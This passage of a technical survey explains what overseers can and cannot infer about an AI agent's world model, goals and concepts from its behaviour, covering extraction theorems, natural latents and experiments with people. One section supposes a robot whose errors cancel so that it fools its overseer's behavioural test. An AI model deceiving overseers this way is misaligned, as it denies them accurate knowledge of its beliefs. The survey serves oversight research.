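The theorem also requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its choices put no limits on what the probabilities could be, even if the agent is optimal. A robot that only ever has to make its next crossing safely needs to know that the long route is safer than the short one, but not how safe either is.

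### Tests of the extraction

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then queried them with goals of increasing depth. For the best-trained agents, the average error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 600. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the regret bound, so the method can work even when an agent is competent only on average.

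However, these agents planned with an explicit model estimated from their experience. The experiment therefore tests whether the algorithm can find a model that is known to be there, not whether agents trained without one develop one. For the least-trained agents, longer goals only reduced the error from 0.171 to 0.155. The algorithm was probably approaching those agents' own inaccurate models.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) extracts models from agents that had no explicit model, using their Q-values, which are an agent's estimates of how much reward will follow each action. The method recovered an accurate model of a simulated two-jointed arm from an agent that had learned to move the arm's fingertip to only four goals. Across networks of different sizes, agents that performed better almost always yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between performance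 and model error. But the method requires Q-values, which contain more information than the agent's choices, so an overseer who sees only what the agent does can't use it.

### Randomised agents and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

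A randomised robot might ring the bell 70 per cent of the time and flash the lamp otherwise. The overseer now looks for the value of *k* at which the bell becomes the more likely move. This requires δ to be below 1/2, because a robot that always tosses a coin between the two options has at least half the best chance of success and reveals nothing. With *m* attempts and *L* = log[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)], the error is at most

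√[ 2P(1 − P)*L* / *m* ] + 2*L*/(3*m*) + 1/*m*.

In Cifuentes's numerical example, P is 0.35, *m* is 20 and δ is 0.2. The formula gives a limit of about 0.23. The switch can only come at a point that yields an estimate of 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35, so the general bound is cautious.

The extension to hidden states is more surprising, since it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. It holds because the goals set no deadline. An agent that can't see where it is can wander at random after its first move and will eventually make all the required attempts. It only has to know which option is more likely to come true, and it may achieve the goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that the result depends on stating goals in terms of the true states. If the goals mention only what the agent observes, and everything looks the same, the best behaviour doesn't depend on the probabilities,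 so nobody can recover them from it. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

Cifuentes also simplifies the queries. The two options for ten crossings cover 1,024 sequences of spills and safe crossings, and the agent has to be competent at goals that complex, but comparing two sequences is enough. Suppose the overseer asks the robot to choose between one crossing with a spill and *r* safe crossings in a row. If the robot puts the chance of a spill at 0.3, it prefers the safe crossings when *r* is 3, since 0.7³ is 0.343, and the spill when *r* is 4, since 0.7⁴ is 0.240. These two answers place the robot's estimate between about 0.276 and 0.318.

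### Whose states and whose beliefs

The overseer wrote these goals, so they describe states in the overseer's terms. Queries about spills return the chance of a spill. If the robot distinguishes crossings by how full the glasses are, the overseer will learn this only by asking about full and half-full glasses separately. An overseer could therefore extract an accurate model of the bar and still miss the categories the robot uses to get around it. The robot must also understand the goals, so the method requires a shared language for stating them, which the customer and the waiter lacked.

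Another limit is that the method of Richens and colleagues is intended to recover the environment's true dynamics, not the subjective model that produces the agent's actions. These differ when the agent is wrong about its environment. If the robot believes that it spills half the time, for example, it switches to the bell only at *k* = 5. At *k* = 4 it flashes the lamp, which has a 15 per cent chance of success, when the bell would have had an 85 per cent chance. Its δ is therefore at least 0.82, and the theorem guarantees only that the estimate of 0.5 is within about 0.34 of the true value.

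An overseer interested in the robot's beliefs would want the answer 0.5. Richens and colleagues show how to get it by redefining competence as doing nearly as well as possible according to the agent's own model. The algorithm then returns that model, with the same bound on the error. This requires the overseer to assume that the agent has a model and acts consistently with it, whereas the original theorem derives the model from competence.

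The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. The method can underestimate what an agent knows, for example if the agent has a good model but plans badly. A researcher who examines the agent's internal activity might find knowledge that its choices don't reveal.

### Predicting conduct in a new environment

Knowing what a system expects under familiar conditions may not be enough to predict what it will do elsewhere. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can conclude. They assume that the system chooses whatever is best according to its world model and that it is grounded, meaning that the model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. The observer has seen those decisions and their results, but not the model.

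In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Blood pressure, simplified to two levels, affects the result. Patients come in five equally common types, which the observer can't tell apart. Every patient then starts taking a second drug that fixes blood pressure at level 1. The table shows two models the AI might have. Each pair gives the result of treatment 0, then of treatment 1.

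| Type of patient | Usual level | Results in training | Level fixed at 1, first model | Level fixed at 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Fails, works | Fails, works | Fails, works |
| 2 | 0 | Fails, works | Fails, fails | Works, fails |
| 3 | 0 | Works, fails | Fails, works | Works, fails |
| 4 | 1 | Works, works | Works, works | Works, works |
| 5 | 0 | Fails, fails | Fails, works | Works, fails |
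| Success rate | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

Both models fit the training data perfectly, but an AI with the first would choose treatment 1 and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0. The models differ only on types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has seen at level 1.

Bellot and colleagues calculate the worst case for each treatment. When the AI receives no other information about the patient, its expected advantage of treatment *d* over treatment *d*\* can be as low as

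P<sub>*d*</sub>(works, level 1) − P<sub>*d*\*</sub>(works, level 1) − [1 − P<sub>*d*\*</sub>(level 1)].

The first two terms come from patients who were at level 1 anyway. The last term covers everyone else, on the assumption that *d* always fails and *d*\* always works for them. For treatment 1 over treatment 0, the result is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and for treatment 0 over treatment 1, it is 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.8. An observer can rule out *d*\* only if the result is positive, so here the observer can rule out neither treatment.

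The bound shows that the observer could have ruled out treatment 0 if more than two-thirds of the training patients had been at level 1, with the same success rates among them. Seeing the AI in several environments can also narrow the range. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, no amount of training data can exclude any decision. Even when nothing has changed, an observer can never conclude from behaviour that the AI expects its decisions to be unfair, meaning that a patient would have fared differently as a member of another group.

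Testing a system under many deliberate changes can reveal more. Levine's survey *Math for AI Safety* (2026) explains a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that adapt well to such changes. Suppose a hidden factor decides which of two treatments works, and an experimenter sets it to favour the first with probability α. An agent that knows α will switch treatments at some value of α. If each treatment can work only when the factor favours it, and the agent switches at α = 0.25, then the agent must rate the first treatment as three times as effective as the second. By combining many such switching points, the experimenter can recover a causal model, which also predicts the effects of interfering with the environment. The experimenter must again know what the agent is trying to achieve.

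### Why goals and beliefs can't be recovered together

Researchers can work out an agent's model, goal or behaviour from the other two. Planning starts from a model and a goal and produces behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and a known environment and works back to the goal. Richens and colleagues start from behaviour and the goal and work back to the model. An observer who has only the behaviour can't determine the goal or the model, because a change in the assumed goal can always be offset by a change in the assumed model.

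The robot waiter could fool its overseer in this way. Suppose it wrongly takes *spill* to mean a crossing without a spill, and also believes that it spills seven times in ten. When asked about at most *k* "spills", it thinks of safe crossings, and it expects three of those in ten. It therefore switches to the bell at *k* = 3, like a robot that understands the word and knows the true risk. It satisfies the regret bound perfectly, and the overseer correctly learns that the chance of a spill is 0.3, although the robot believes it is 0.7. The two errors cancel out, like the altered dictionary entries in Quine's example.

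The overseer might expose them by letting the robot make some crossings and learn from the results. If the robot corrected its belief but still misunderstood the word, it would switch at *k* = 7. This test works only if the overseer can assume that the robot learns sensibly.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that without such an assumption, behaviour does not determine what an agent wants. The paper divides an agent into a reward function, which specifies what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes the agent's false beliefs, biases and limited foresight. Even if an observer knows the environment and exactly what a person would do in every state, any reward function fits the behaviour, given a suitable planner. The person might want nothing and act from fixed habit.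 They might want, at each moment, to do exactly what they are doing. Or they might want the opposite of what they do, and always choose the worst option by their own standards.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of behaviour doesn't single out the realistic one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the strange ones contain little else, so they are among the shortest. A realistic account of someone's wants and biases is longer. Reversing both parts of that account, so that the person wants the opposite and is bad at getting it, adds almost nothing to its length. The argument is only partly formal, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that favours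 the realistic account.

More observation helps if the agent is known to be rational. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an observer who can choose the environments can learn an optimal agent's reward function, leaving only harmless uncertainty about details such as the scale on which the agent measures rewards. But the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe can remain however many environments the observer uses. They conclude that the observer has to make assumptions about what people want or how they reason, which observation alone can't supply.

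Economists who study human choices routinely make such assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes research that inferred what professional tennis players believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances of winning, which was possible because it is reasonable to assume that they want to win. Other studies assume that people's beliefs are correct and infer their preferences. If that assumption is wrong, the inferred preferences are wrong too, even when the model fits the observed choices perfectly, and its predictions for new situations may fail.

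Developers choose the objective an AI system trains on, but the system may have adopted a proxy, a different goal that correlated with the objective during training. An overseer may therefore not be in the same position as the tennis researchers. Bellot and colleagues calculate how this affects the worst cases in the medical example. If the AI's own measure agrees at least 90 per cent of the time when a patient recovers by the official measure, the worst cases fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If nothing is known about how the two measures are related, both fall to −1, which provides no information.

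### What remains open

The extraction theorems assume that the overseer can ask as many questions as needed, and the theorem about adaptable agents also assumes exact answers. If the agent acts partly at random, the overseer sees only individual actions and has to estimate the probabilities behind them. If a robot rings the bell 55 per cent of the time, the overseer has to repeat the same query about 400 times to be reasonably sure that the robot rings it more than half the time.

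In a September 2026 list of open problems, Levine asks how many of an agent's actions an observer would need to sample to recover the causal structure and its probabilities to a chosen accuracy, and how that number grows as the agent becomes less competent. The problem concerns Richens and Everitt's setting, with yes-or-no variables and a known goal. Levine suggests starting with two variables, where one can calculate exactly which models fit the observed behaviour.

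Even in this problem, the goal and the variables are given. Cifuentes leaves open which parts of an environment an observer could recover from an agent whose goals refer only to what the agent can observe. Levine also asks whose variables a recovered model uses, and counts experiments that alter the agent's inputs or internal activity among the later, harder problems.

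## Whether the machine's categories have human counterparts

Every method so far assumes that a correct translation exists. The waiter can learn that *beer* means *birra* because Italian has a word for beer. An AI system might predict the world exactly as well as its overseer and still have categories that no human word fits. Levine names two theories, natural latents and condensation, as first answers to whether this can happen.

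### Equal predictions from different categories

Suppose the overseer and the robot waiter both predict what a customer will order on two visits. The overseer divides customers into two equally common types. Beer lovers order beer nine times in ten and wine otherwise, and wine lovers do the reverse. The robot has three types: 32 per cent of customers always order beer, 32 per cent always order wine, and 36 per cent are undecided and choose at random, with equal odds, on each visit.

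| Orders | Overseer's calculation | Robot's calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, beer | ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 | 0.32 + 0.36 × ¼ | 0.41 |
| Beer, wine | ½ × 0.09 + ½ × 0.09 | 0.36 × ¼ | 0.09 |
| Wine, beer | ½ × 0.09 + ½ × 0.09 | 0.36 × ¼ | 0.09 |
| Wine, wine | ½ × 0.01 + ½ × 0.81 | 0.32 + 0.36 × ¼ | 0.41 |

No record of paired orders could show which model is better. The models also give the same probabilities for three visits and first differ at four, where the chance of four beers is 0.328 in the overseer's model and 0.3425 in the robot's.

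The overseer's categories don't match the robot's. If a customer orders two beers, the overseer is 99 per cent sure that the customer is a beer lover. The robot gives a 78 per cent chance that the customer always orders beer and a 22 per cent chance that the customer is undecided. So *beer lover* overlaps with two of the robot's categories, and *undecided* has no counterpart among the overseer's. A different robot might share the overseer's types but split the beer lovers into those who pay in cash and those who pay by card, even though how they pay makes no difference to what they order.

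### What a one-to-one translation does

Chocron and Schorlemmer's learners assume that each word has exactly one counterpart. If the robot has one word for beer lovers who pay cash and another for those who pay by card, a one-to-one translation can pair only one of them with *beer lover*, and the other is translated wrongly or not at all. Treating the two words as synonyms easily fixes this, but the overseer then loses the distinction between cash and card, which matters only if a task depends on it.

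When the machine's categories only partly overlap with human ones, the learner settles on the nearest match. These methods measure confidence by how much better a match fits than its alternatives, so confidence can approach 1 for a match that fits most of the time but not always, if the alternatives fit worse.

The learner also assigns a reading to a word with no counterpart, because it rescales the word's values to add up to 1. For *undecided*, the protocol would probably count against *beer lover* and *wine lover* about equally often. The learner's table would look the same as it does for a word whose translation it hasn't found yet, and more practice wouldn't help.

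One alternative is to translate with probabilities. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considers an agent that adopts a new model of the world and must restate its goals in the new terms. He maps each state of one model to a probability distribution over the states of the other. The map depends only on the structure of the models, not on their labels, and he chooses it so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible.

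In the bar, such a map would translate *undecided* as an even chance of *beer lover* or *wine lover*. This translation is better than either word alone, but it loses what made the category useful. An overseer who heard it would expect the customer to order one beer and one wine 18 per cent of the time, while the robot expects this 50 per cent of the time.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask in *Natural Latents* when one agent can be certain that its concepts translate into another's. They consider two agents that agree exactly on the probabilities of the data and on how to divide the data into parts, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, such as a customer's first and second visits. The agents may still use different latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that a model uses to explain the data, such as the customer's type.

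A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** for anyone who knows Λ, the parts are independent, so P(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> | λ) = P(*x*<sub>1</sub> | λ) × P(*x*<sub>2</sub> | λ).
- **Redundancy:** each part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) = *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>) for some functions *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>.

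Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable region of the gas reveals the temperature (redundancy), and given the temperature, the molecules in one region carry almost no further information about those in a distant one (mediation). In the bar, both sets of customer types satisfy mediation, but neither satisfies redundancy, because a single order doesn't reveal a customer's type.

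If the overseer's latent variable is natural, the robot's latent variable satisfies mediation, and the overseer and robot agree about the data, then by the translation theorem the overseer's variable is a function of the robot's. Anyone who knew the value of the robot's variable could therefore work out the overseer's.

In the exact case, the overseer's variable equals both *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) and *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>). For any fixed value of the robot's variable, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are independent by mediation, so *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) and *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>) are independent too. Two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if neither varies. Each value of the robot's variable therefore goes with a single value of the overseer's.

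If both variables are natural, each is a function of the other, and they differ only in how the parties label the values. Otherwise, only one is guaranteed to be a function of the other. For example, if the robot splits one of the overseer's natural categories in two, the robot's category determines the overseer's, but the overseer's category doesn't determine which of the robot's two applies.

### Why the conditions are the most general ones

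Suppose the overseer wants a guarantee that holds for any latent variable the robot might use, as long as it satisfies mediation. The robot could use either part of the data, *X*<sub>1</sub> or *X*<sub>2</sub>, as its latent variable. Both choices satisfy mediation because once one part is fixed, that part can't vary with the other. For the guarantee to cover both choices, the overseer's variable must be a function of *X*<sub>1</sub> alone and also of *X*<sub>2</sub> alone, which is the redundancy condition.

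The argument assumes that the overseer's variable satisfies mediation. Commenters on *Natural Latents* pointed out that without this assumption a constant would qualify, because it is a function of everything. The conditions are also necessary only for a guarantee that holds for every possible robot. Two robots of the same make could share a category that meets neither condition.

The case of the robot that uses *X*<sub>1</sub> also shows that the guarantee can be weak. A robot that merely stored a recording of the first visit would count as having the overseer's category, because someone could calculate the category from the recording. The theorem implies only that the robot has enough information to determine the category. The robot may have no separate feature for it, and the calculation may be difficult.

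### Batches of orders and tosses

A category that fails redundancy can nearly satisfy it if each part contains more data. For example, let *X*<sub>1</sub> be a customer's first eleven orders and *X*<sub>2</sub> the next eleven. If the overseer's model is right, the majority of eleven orders gives the wrong type only about three times in 10,000.

The approximate version of the theorem measures such errors by entropy, the average uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. One order leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the overseer's type, and eleven leave about 0.0015. If the robot's variable misses mediation by ε<sub>med</sub> and the overseer's misses redundancy by at most ε<sub>red</sub> for each part, then

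H(overseer's variable | robot's variable) ≤ ε<sub>med</sub> + 2ε<sub>red</sub>.

Here this is about 0.003 bits for any robot whose variable satisfies mediation exactly. Any such robot that makes the same predictions as the overseer about these batches must therefore have the information that separates beer lovers from wine lovers. The robot with three types is not a counterexample, because its predictions differ from the overseer's for batches of this length.

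Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case, a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone tosses it in two batches of 1,000. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. The majority side, meaning the one that comes up more often, nearly satisfies redundancy, since knowing one batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side in the other. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, the bias determines the majority side to within about 0.12 bits.

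But the majority fails mediation. A batch with a majority of heads may have 510 heads or 990, and if the first batch has 990, the second will probably have a similar number. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the majority accounts for less than one bit.

The bias has the opposite problem, because no finite batch determines it exactly. Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias of a die to be approximately natural if each part contains 500 rolls. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) uses a more lenient measure of redundancy, which is how much someone who had seen the first batch would still learn about the bias from the second. Doubling the data halves the variance of the estimate, so the second batch adds ½ log<sub>2</sub> 2, or half a bit, of information, however long the batches are.

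Longer batches don't reduce this error below half a bit, but each batch gives more information about the bias (about 4.4 bits at 1,000 tosses), so the error becomes a smaller share of that information. Rounding the bias is a compromise. Keeping more decimal places explains more of the connection between the batches, but the batches then give different rounded values more often.

### How fragile the conditions are

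Exact natural latents are rare. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) describes two copies of a fair coin toss in which a fresh toss replaces the second copy one time in a hundred. The copies share 0.955 bits of information, but the only variable that both determine exactly is a constant. For data with a joint normal distribution, the best compromise between the two conditions for a natural latent leaves an error of about a fifth of a bit when the parts are very similar.

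When the obvious concept fails, a coarser one may still be available. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gives the example of a room whose temperature affects both a mirror and your skin. You can't tell the exact temperature from a foggy mirror or from goose bumps. But if the mirror and your skin change at about the same temperature, you can tell from either one whether the room is above or below it.

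Wentworth and Lorell thought in August 2025 that they had proved that such a coarser variable always exists, but the proof contained an error they couldn't repair. In *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (2026), Lorell published a computer-checked proof, written with the help of language models, that the coarser variable's total error is at most 1,771 times that of the original. Contributors soon reduced this factor to 96. For the coin, the bias has a total error of one bit, so the proof guarantees only that the coarser variable's error is at most 96 bits. This bound is useless because the batches share only 3.9 bits. Lorell's numerical experiments suggest that the true factor is about 2.

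The assumption that the agents agree about the data is more troubling. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell imagine a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output equals the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2<sup>−50</sup>, about one in a quadrillion.

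The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference, between the two agents' predictions is only about 50 bits, since roughly 50 bits of evidence would move either agent to the other's view. But the first agent's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, and the second agent's is empty. Agents whose predictions differ only slightly by this measure can therefore have completely different concepts.

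One reader replied that these agents have very different beliefs about the world, and that an AI system and a person probably don't differ in this way. That seems right for everyday objects. The reply is less reassuring when an AI system predicts some domain much better than its overseer, because the two then disagree about the data in that domain. Wentworth and Lorell have since proved a bound that allows for disagreement for one way of constructing the latent variable, but it becomes looser as the number of variables grows.

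### Concepts that correspond only in groups

A real model has many connected latent variables. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation sorts these variables by which observations they influence. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) explains that two models can correspond even if their individual variables don't.

For example, suppose the weather affects how much everyone in the bar drinks, and each table also has its own habits. The overseer records how much a table drinks. The robot records how much more it drinks than the average table that evening. Neither figure is enough to calculate the other, but anyone who also knows the evening's average can convert between them.

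Eisenstat proves that this holds generally in the ideal case, where each model uses as little information as possible to describe every group of observations. A variable in one model is then a function of the matching variable in the other, together with all the variables that influence both those observations and others. In the approximate case, information may leak into neighbouring concepts, so a good translation may need a somewhat larger group of concepts. The theorem about natural latents is the special case of a single shared variable. A learner that pairs words one at a time would miss these correspondences.

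### Whether trained networks meet the conditions

No one seems to have directly tested yet whether the variables in a large trained network satisfy mediation and redundancy. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* only suggests that someone could test the theory's predictions on networks.

Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect natural latents in trained systems. A natural latent contains the least information of any variable that satisfies mediation, so using it would help a system with limited capacity predict one part of the data from another. It also contains the most information of any variable that satisfies redundancy, so tracking it would help a system that must cope with missing inputs. Training might plausibly favour natural latents for these reasons, but nobody has proved that it does.

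They also cite indirect evidence. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have a short list of likely meanings. Researchers have found features in neural networks that people can interpret, and according to Huh and colleagues (2024), different networks tend to develop similar internal representations. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) had already taken such findings as a sign that the concepts inside networks are not totally alien. But researchers are more likely to recognise features they have words for, so a list of interpretable features gives little indication of how many others there are.

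In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla and colleagues (2026) studied networks that represent pictures and text in a common space. They found that a small set of features active for both pictures and text accounted for all of the match between the two. Removing the features active only for pictures or only for text did not harm performance.

A picture and its caption are two views of one scene, so the features they share resemble variables that satisfy redundancy. The remaining features are categories without a counterpart. But developers typically train such networks to match pictures with captions, which directly rewards shared features. A network trained for a different objective might rely heavily on features that have no match in text.

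Different language models can also exchange internal states. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, describes methods that learn a common internal space for different models without changing the models. These methods show that workable translations between machines exist, but they require access to the internals of both machines, and the translations contain no human words.

The evidence that machines resemble people is weaker. The two networks in the picture game developed representations of photographs that were similar to each other but quite different from the input, which grouped the photographs by kind. Two machines can therefore agree closely on categories that people wouldn't recognise. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives the difference between human and AI representations as a reason researchers need to reverse-engineer networks.

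Wentworth warns against applying the theory directly to language models, and writes that anyone who tries is probably deeply confused about both. A reader also objected that people often care about things that ordinary sensors can't determine. For example, a customer's orders and tip may not reveal whether they enjoyed the evening. Such a concept fails the redundancy condition, so the theorem guarantees nothing about it.

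### From existence to discovery

The theorem gives no method for finding a translation by interaction, even where one must exist. Suppose the robot has natural categories for the overseer's two types of customer and calls them *ka* and *mo*. The theorem guarantees that one word means beer lovers and the other means wine lovers, but it does not determine which is which. If the protocol treats the two words alike, no amount of practice will reveal the answer.

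An overseer who can see the orders has an easier task, because a single customer with eleven orders, whom the robot calls *ka*, would nearly always be enough to show which category *ka* refers to. But this relies on the robot using its words for those categories, and the theorem concerns only the variables in the robot's model, not the signals it sends. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents who share natural latents must still do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents, and over which parts of the world.

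## Experiments in which people learn a machine's concepts and conventions

Most of the learners described so far were programs, which can practise thousands of times. In a few experiments, the learner was a person, with a machine as partner or teacher. In each experiment, the person and the machine share something from the start, such as a set of labels, the rules of a game or the English language.

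### Agreeing on names for things that look different

In the machine-only naming games described earlier, every agent could identify the thing it was naming. *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder task, in which a person and a computer agent received different information about the same objects. The objects were ten notched circles belonging to three overlapping groups. The person saw the circles in grey, with their lightness, size and notch angle visible. The agent received three numbers describing each circle's colour, including its lightness. Neither could sort the circles into the correct groups alone.

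The person and the agent shared three labels (A, B and C) but had no agreement about what they meant. In each exchange, both knew which circle they were discussing, and one proposed a label for it, which the other accepted or rejected. They took turns proposing, and nobody told them whether a label was right. They went through the circles 20 times, for a total of 200 exchanges.

The agent's acceptance rule comes from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method of sampling from a probability distribution. The agent sorts the circles into private categories by colour, and estimates how common each category is among the circles with a given label. If *c* is its category for the present circle, *s* its current label and *s*\* the proposed one, it accepts the proposal with probability

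min(1, P(*c* | *s*\*) / P(*c* | *s*)).

For example, suppose the agent has put a circle in its category of reddish things and currently labels it B, and the person proposes A. The agent estimates that 60 per cent of the circles labelled B are reddish, and 30 per cent of those labelled A. The ratio is 0.5, so the agent accepts half the time. If the agent currently labelled the circle A and the person proposed B, the ratio would be 2 and the agent would always accept.

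This rule combines the two parties' evidence although neither sees the other's. Suppose the person, judging by size and angle, proposes A for this circle 80 per cent of the time and B otherwise. When the agent has the label B, it switches to A with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. When it has A, it switches to B with probability 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. In the long run, it has A two-thirds of the time. Someone who knew all the features would reach the same odds by Bayes' rule, because the person's evidence favours A by 4 to 1 and the agent's favours B by 2 to 1, which combine to favour A by 2 to 1.

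Okumura and colleagues compared this agent with one that accepted every proposal and one that rejected every proposal. All three agents also made their own proposals, which the person could accept or reject. To score the results, the experimenters calculated how a model with all five features would distribute the labels, and compared this with the labels each party used in the last five rounds. They matched up the letters before comparing, since it makes no difference which group has the label A. A score of 1 means identical distributions and 0 means no overlap.

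| Agent's response to proposals | People | Agent's agreement with the jointly informed answer | Person's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis–Hastings rule | 26 | 0.765 | 0.728 |
| Always accepts | 20 | 0.717 | 0.722 |
| Always rejects | 23 | 0.468 | 0.650 |

The difference between 0.765 and 0.717 was not statistically significant (p = 0.227), so the experiment doesn't show that weighing proposals works better than accepting them all. Both agents did far better than the one that rejected everything. Their scores may have been close because the people paired with the always-accepting agent still weighed its proposals, so their labels could reflect both views even though the agent did no weighing. None of the differences between the groups of people was significant.

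The agent's labels changed more than its categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the true groups, the labels of the Metropolis–Hastings agent rose from 0.06 to 0.61. Its private categories ended at 0.51, and the three types of agent did not differ significantly in their private categories. People's own groupings improved only from 0.44 to 0.49 with this agent. Part of the improvement in the labels did not come from the person, since the labels of the agent that rejected everything still rose from −0.06 to 0.40.

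A person can therefore use an informative label from a machine without learning the category behind it. The people in this experiment could not have learned the agent's colour categories, because they never saw the colours.

People also behaved roughly as the rule predicts, although nobody had taught it to them. Okumura and colleagues estimated each person's categories and calculated the rule's probability of accepting each of the agent's proposals. On the fitted line, people accepted about 20 per cent of the proposals that the rule would certainly reject and 85 per cent of those it would certainly accept. Individuals varied widely. The researchers excluded 21 of the 90 recruits for inactivity or for not following the instructions, including people who never changed a classification.

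### Reading the purpose of a hint

Unlike the labels in the naming game, every message in the cooperative card game Hanabi has an exact literal meaning from the start, and players have to decide whether it means anything more. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. Together they build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names one colour or one number and points to all the matching cards in the partner's hand. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives.

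If a hint identifies only one card as red, it literally means that this card is red and the others are not. But the partner could have given many other hints, and may have chosen this one because the card is safe to play. Experienced players have conventions for interpreting such choices.

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measure how much better people do than the literal messages would lead one to expect:

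convention gap = predicted failure rate − actual failure rate.

The prediction uses the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see. Suppose the hints have established that a card is red or blue and has a number from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 will fit. After the player rules out the cards in view, eight possible copies remain. Three of them would fit (one red 2 and two blue 4s), so the predicted chance of failure is 5/8. If players played many such cards and failed only one time in eight, the gap between the predicted and actual failure rates would be 50 percentage points.

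Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games under three conditions: the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what the game has shown, and the partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through what those choices literally reveal. Every order of the deck that fits the game so far is then equally likely, so the predicted chance of failure is the true one. If the first two conditions hold and a gap remains, the partner's choices must have carried extra information. As a check, they simulated partners that met all three conditions and found a gap of −0.01 points over two million plays.

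| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| – with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| – with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| – with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |
| AI with AI | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

All the players shared the rules and the literal meaning of the hints. The human pairs probably shared much more, because their games came from a website whose community publishes a system of conventions. Their larger gap may therefore reflect their experience as well as the fact that their partners were human.

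Comparing the three AI partners, which come from a 2017 study, is more informative. Full and Intentional choose hints by reasoning about what the person will do in response, while Outer doesn't. People took similar literal risks with all three but failed much more often with Outer. All 22 people who had played at least three games each with Full and Outer had a larger gap between literal risk and failure rate with Full. Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand, but when people played a card directly after a hint, they failed 31 per cent of the time with Outer and about 8 per cent with each of the others. A hint that conveys more facts can therefore be less useful than one chosen with the listener's next move in mind.

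These results don't prove that people worked out what their partner intended. A player who plays whatever card the partner points to will also do well if the partner points to playable cards. Fukushima and colleagues simulated such a player, and its gap reached 15.5 points. But people seem to choose cards by more than the literal content. When members of human pairs played a card, the card with the lowest literal risk would have failed 15.6 per cent of the time, compared with 5.3 per cent for the cards they chose. With Outer, the difference was only 1.4 points, which could be chance.

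People may also look for a purpose where there is none. When people paired with other people played cards that no hint had pointed to, they failed 22 per cent of the time, far below the predicted 69 per cent. People with AI partners failed 84 per cent of the time, above the predicted 72 per cent. They may have been applying conventions that the programs didn't follow, although the gap could have other explanations.

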